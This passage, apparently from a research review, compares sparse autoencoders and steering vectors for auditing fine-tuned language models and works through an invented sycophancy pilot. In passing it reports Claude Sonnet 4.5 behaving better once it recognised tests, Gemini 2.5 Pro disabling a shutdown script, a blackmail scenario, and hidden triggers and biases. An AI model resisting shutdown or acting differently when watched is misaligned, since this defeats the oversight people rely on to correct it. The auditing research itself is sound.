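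The SAE and language-model methods had similar accuracy and frequency across three pairs of models, but the SAE's descriptions were more literal. For a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method described the change as more tables, while the SAE method described it as more of the pipe and hyphen characters used to draw them. A count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Only the language-model method detected that the average length of the Qwen model's answers had fallen from about 496 tokens to 68.

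Neither of Kempf and colleagues' methods discovered that a version of Gemma 2 9B assumed its users were women. The assumption almost never appeared in the model's answers, so no analysis of those answers could have revealed it. Karvonen and colleagues' Activation Oracle nearly always identified the assumed gender, which is a good argument for examining activations. But the Oracle was asked directly about gender, whereas Kempf and colleagues' methods had to find the topic without that hint.

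### Known and unknown concepts

In the 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the good and bad results for SAEs. A team that knows which concept it is looking for can collect examples and fit a direction to them, whereas an SAE is limited to the directions it learned. SAEs are useful when the team doesn't know the concept, because it can look through the dictionary without labelled examples.

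The detection results fit this claim well. Difference in means and ordinary probes did at least as well as SAEs on known concepts, usually with far fewer resources. For control, the *AXBENCH* results fit the claim if the team uses a good direction, although several directions fitted to labelled examples did worse than the SAE. Xie's results on mathematics are only weak evidence against the claim, since one word in the prompt had almost the same effect as the SAE latent. Jørgensen and Hansen's reply is compatible with the claim because they looked for latents that worked before settling on the concepts.

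The evidence that SAEs help find unknown features is mixed. OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona by ranking latents, without having named it in advance. In *AuditBench*, the agent didn't know the behaviours in advance either, but SAEs gave it little help. Kempf and colleagues' language model found unknown differences about as well as their SAE did.

Directions have also helped researchers discover unknown behaviours. The activation difference lens identified the topic of narrow fine-tuning from the average difference between two models' activations. In Herbster and colleagues' work, the investigator used a vector for honesty, a known concept, to uncover behaviours otherwise unrelated to it. In both cases, the researchers could construct a useful contrast without knowing what they would find.

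A team's ability to construct such a contrast may therefore matter more than its ability to name the concept. Almost any fine-tuned model can be contrasted with the original model. An SAE then has its clearest advantage when the contrast mixes several changes, as it did in the misaligned copies of GPT-4o.

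## Why a pilot starts with steering, and when it should go further

At first, a team rarely knows whether its contrast mixes several changes, and it may not know whether fine-tuning caused the behaviour it is worried about. The team has to answer such questions with little effort in a small pilot study, so it makes sense to try simple steering before training a dictionary.

### The argument for waiting

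The argument for starting with steering has four premises. A pilot should find out, with as little work as possible, whether there is any signal to study. A difference in means needs few examples and no training. If this method fails, the team can usually find out why. Training a dictionary involves more choices, and any bad choice can produce a null result. If these premises hold, the team should start with a direction and train a dictionary only if the direction leaves an important question open.

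The main reason to start with steering is that failures are easier to investigate. Someone who steers with a difference in means chooses the examples, the layer and the strength. If nothing happens, they can check whether the vector separates new examples, try other layers and extend the range of strengths, all without training anything. If someone searches an SAE for a flattery latent and finds none, the cause could be the layer, the number of latents, the sparsity, the training text, the random seed or the labels. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B alone, Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs in seven sizes, each at several levels of sparsity.

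Even the training objective has no clear best choice. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a short final stage that trains the SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. This removed 20% to 50% of the extra prediction loss that the SAE's reconstructions cause. But on tests of how useful the latents are, some scores rose and others fell.

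Extra choices weaken a null result, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has a usable flattery direction, each choice has a 90% chance of being good enough, and neither tool ever gives a false positive. A tool that requires three choices has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of finding an existing direction, so a null result lowers the chance that the direction exists from 50% to 21%. With six choices, the chance of finding it is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and a null result lowers the chance that it exists only to 32%.

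The premise that failure is informative needs a qualification, because a trained vector such as ReFT-r1 may still steer where the average fails.

### What each tool costs

A direction in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 75 million, or 32,768 times as many.

The gap in data is larger. A direction would need 28,800 tokens if each of the 144 examples in *AXBENCH* were 200 tokens long. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their smallest SAEs, 8 billion for most of the others and 16 billion for those with about a million latents. At the precision they used, 4 billion activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B take up about 37 terabytes, while a direction takes up 9 kilobytes.

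Other researchers have used much less. Karvonen gives 250 million to 5 billion tokens as the typical range. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) reports runs of about three hours on 150 million tokens for the first version of Gemma 2B, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses comparison SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on about 50 million tokens. Most teams can manage a three-hour run, so on a small model the computation alone is a weak reason to wait. The team still has to label the latents, test them by steering and perhaps train again with different settings.

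Using ready-made SAEs avoids training new ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers the whole Gemma 3 family. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it includes SAEs for every layer of ten models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Half of these are chat models, whereas the original Gemma Scope concentrated on base models. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the developers as saying that producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

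For finding latents connected to behavioural traits, Google DeepMind recommends starting with residual-stream SAEs that have about 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active per token. The release includes these at four depths in each model, along with other sizes and sparsities. The team can start with the recommended settings, but a null result may still come from a bad choice by the SAE's developers.

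Other model families have fewer public options. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists public transcoders, which are sparse networks that approximate a feedforward block, for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and four sizes of Qwen 3. A team that is free to choose which model to fine-tune for its pilot can save a lot of work by picking one that already has dictionaries.

### Method minimalism and its critics

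In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the preference for simple tools a general rule, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls method minimalism. The team advises researchers to choose a task with a measurable result, try the simplest methods first (such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning), and use complex methods only when these fail. It warns that every layer of complexity adds another setting to tune, more code and more places for bugs.

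Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but only because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the vector might itself contain something related to misalignment, which would confound the result, but doubts that it does.

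In another case, the team didn't need activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The team also regrets spending months in 2024 improving the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error in SAEs without learning whether the SAEs were useful for anything. Testing them on practical tasks, such as building probes for unfamiliar data, was more informative.

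Critics object that such a rule rewards only what the chosen metric can measure. A vector that reduces flattery would count as progress even if researchers learned nothing from it about how the model produces flattery. If only such results count, researchers will give up too early on dictionaries that reveal real structure but don't beat a prompt on any task. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had tried to plan for it.

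The audit of Sonnet 4.5 partly supports the critics. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but did not increase its misaligned behaviour in a blackmail scenario. A team that measured only those mentions would have rated all these vectors equally. The Anthropic researchers found the difference by exploring. They generally use objective tasks more to check an insight at the end of a project than to guide the project.

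Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. But the team replies that a task can test understanding directly, for example by having researchers predict an intervention's effect before trying it. That is a good answer for a pilot, where the only decision is what to do next. The criticism is stronger against applying the same rule to every project in the field.

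Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, takes a similar position on deployed models. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on extensive adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term. He notes that OpenAI dealt with extreme sycophancy in GPT-4o this way, apparently without help from studying its activations. But he would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually. His argument supports postponing a dictionary in one pilot, but it doesn't support waiting for others to develop better dictionaries.

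### Changes that nobody thought to contrast

A more serious objection is that contrasting prompts can find only differences that someone thought to build into them. A pilot on flattery can therefore succeed completely and still miss a more important change.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model, as the activation difference lens does, avoids this problem. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use an even simpler comparison that requires only the models' next-token scores. For a vocabulary token v after the text x, they calculate

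Δᵥ(x) = score of v in the fine-tuned model − score of v in the base model.

One suggested method is to run the original and fine-tuned models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts, list the 100 vocabulary tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count how often each token appears in these lists. A model fine-tuned on baking documents may give "cake" a higher score on unrelated text without making it likely enough to appear in an answer. Counting the increases can reveal this change even when the model's answers don't.

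Kocher and colleagues tested the method on models trained on narrow data mixed with different amounts of ordinary text. It found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every ratio, including two ordinary samples for each narrow one. An investigating agent that received the tokens also described the training more accurately. The researchers recommend the method as one of the first steps in any audit, and it is a good addition to a pilot because it needs few resources.

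Comparisons between models still tend to miss rare triggers. The suggested settings cover 30,000 positions. If a trigger occurs once in a million tokens and its appearances are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 3%. A 95% chance would require about 3 million positions, and a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text wouldn't appear however many positions the team used. Choosing different text can help. When Kocher and colleagues tested a model with 52 hidden biases, Spanish text revealed words for colours, which matched a bias that applied only to answers in Spanish.

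Ordinary text had already produced words related to at least a third of the biases, such as "chocolate" for a bias about recipes. But the researchers knew the biases, so they could match the words to them afterwards. An auditor who saw only "decimal" or "Swift" might not guess what the model had learned about decimal places or the Swift programming language.

Several changes at once are another difficulty. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the score increases into a matrix M, with one row per position and one column per vocabulary token, and approximate it as

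M ≈ WH.

None of the entries in W or H can be negative. Each row of H is a weighted list of tokens, treated as a topic, and each row of W shows how strongly the topics appear at one position. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, one topic contained words about baking and another words about code. A third consisted mostly of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The separation was imperfect, as "Cake" appeared in all three lists. The lists don't provide vectors for steering, so a team would need a direction or a dictionary to test whether the topics correspond to separate changes inside the model.

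Broad post-training is even harder to analyse. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the averaged differences between base and chat models were generally no clearer than a baseline. When fine-tuning changes hundreds of behaviours slightly, a short list of tokens or a few average vectors can't describe them all, so a dictionary is a more reasonable next step.

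### A staged pilot on an invented model

Suppose a software company fine-tunes the chat version of Gemma 3 4B on 5,000 customer-support conversations. Customers then complain that the model agrees with everything they say. The team gives itself two weeks, the time Google DeepMind's researchers try to allow before checking whether an exploratory project is making progress. The company and all the results in this example are invented. "Base model" here means the chat version before the company's fine-tuning.

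The team writes 200 questions in which a customer makes a mistaken claim or shares poor work, and a grading model counts the flattering answers. The base model flatters the customer in 12% of its answers and the fine-tuned model in 46%. The standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Telling the fine-tuned model to be candid reduces the rate to 20%. That may be enough for the company, but it doesn't explain what fine-tuning changed.

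The models flatter at clearly different rates, which justifies looking at activations. If the rates had been equal, the team would have had no difference to explain, and it could have compared the models' answers and next-token scores on a wider range of text to look for whatever the customers had noticed.

The team divides the questions into 72 for building a vector, 40 for choosing the layer and strength, and 88 for the final test. It collects a flattering answer and a plain answer to each of the 72 questions, runs the base model on both, and takes the difference between the average activations to get the mean-difference vector v. At several layers, v separates flattering from plain answers on the 40 questions, so steering with it is worth trying.

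In the steering sweep, the team adds v to the base model at a range of strengths and subtracts it from the fine-tuned model. It also tests 19 control vectors of the same length as v, made from the differences between random pairs of activations. Each control goes through the same search for the best strength, so that v doesn't have a larger effect merely because it was tuned more carefully. If v were no better than the controls, it would still have a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect.

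An experiment by Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, shows why such controls matter. They tried to make two Gemma chat models fail biology questions by fixing biology latents at large negative values whenever they were active. They then pushed at the same times along the decoder vectors of randomly chosen latents instead. In Gemma 2 2B, the random vectors worked much worse than the biology vectors. In the first version of Gemma 2B, they worked about as well, so the particular direction seems not to have mattered there.

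A team should test a wide range of strengths, because setting a latent to zero can miss its influence. In the same work, setting one of the older model's biology latents to zero had no noticeable effect on the answer to a test question. The answer changed only when Farrell and colleagues set the latent to about −18 or lower, although its highest natural value on biology questions was about 11.

The company's team gets these results on the 88 held-out questions:

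| Model | Vector | Flattering answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 13% | 180 |
| Base | Best control | 17% | 190 |
| Base | v added | 43% | 310 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 45% | 185 |
| Fine-tuned | v subtracted | 16% | 95 |

The vector steers flattery far better than the best control does, but it also changes answer length, which fine-tuning barely affected. If length had stayed the same and the team wanted only to control flattery, the pilot could have ended here. Steering works but changes two behaviours together, so the team has a reason to try an SAE.

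**Ready-made base SAE.** The team downloads an SAE for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B and uses it to compare the average codes of the flattering and plain answers, then those of the fine-tuned and base models. Latents for praise and for agreement rise in both comparisons. A latent for detailed explanations rises only in the first, so the length effect probably came from the examples. The team fixes this by rebuilding v from answers of equal length, which requires no further use of the SAE.

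Steering the base model with the praise and agreement latents raises flattery only to 28%. Adding the difference between the two models' average reconstruction errors also raises it, to 26%. The SAE's latents therefore lack something that promotes flattery, which justifies training a dictionary on both models.

A difference SAE is the simpler choice if the team wants to know what changed at one layer, but a crosscoder is better if the team needs to know whether a feature was already present in the base model. The training text for either should include support conversations. The company's 5,000 conversations, at 400 tokens each, provide 2 million tokens. That is eight times as many as Kumar used for his difference SAEs, but a hundredth of what Minder and colleagues used for their crosscoders, so the team adds general chat text.

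The difference SAE learns a latent that is active when a customer threatens to cancel a subscription. New prompts confirm that the model flatters these customers more often, in 80% of answers compared with 35% for other customers. Such threats were too rare in the original questions to influence v much. Now that the team knows about them, it can compute the difference in means between conversations with and without a threat to cancel, and test it on new prompts.

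The team would also have had reason to train this dictionary if v had failed to steer even though the models clearly behaved differently. In that case, it should first have tried training a single vector on the same 72 pairs of answers, because this takes much less work and might have succeeded where the average failed.

**Verbaliser.** Steering with one other latent changes the answers, but the team can't tell what it represents from the examples that activate it most. This justifies using a verbaliser, preferably one already trained for the model. Given the activation differences on tokens where the latent is active, the verbaliser describes a customer who expects a discount. The team treats this as a guess, because verbalisers can invent details or infer them from the context. To test it, the team writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the customer mentions a discount. If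 the fine-tuned model's answers differ within pairs and the base model's don't, the description was useful, even if it wasn't completely accurate.

### When to begin with a dictionary

Starting with steering makes less sense when nobody can say what might have changed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that his team also found SAEs more useful for unknown concepts than for known ones. In one case, an SAE revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a named person or thing. Google DeepMind finds this convincing partly because the search for these latents made no reference to refusing to answer, yet the latents affected whether a model said it didn't know.

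A team in this position should still compare the two models' answers and next-token scores first. Kempf and colleagues found that a language model was about as good as an SAE-based method at describing differences between answers. If these comparisons reveal nothing, or an unclear mixture of differences, a dictionary can suggest candidate features for the team to test by steering.

A team can also use a ready-made SAE before steering because it is easy to run. Google DeepMind notes that which methods count as simple depends on what is available, and gives trained transcoders as an example. If the SAE fits the fine-tuned model's activations well, running it on the examples used for the difference in means adds little work. The team can then see possible side effects before it starts the steering sweep.

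Some projects need many latents from the start. A company that releases a new version of its model every month may want to track thousands of possible changes, and it can reuse one dictionary for as long as that dictionary fits the new versions. Researchers who want to know whether fine-tuning mostly reweights old features also need a dictionary, because they can't learn from a single direction how many features changed or whether any are new.
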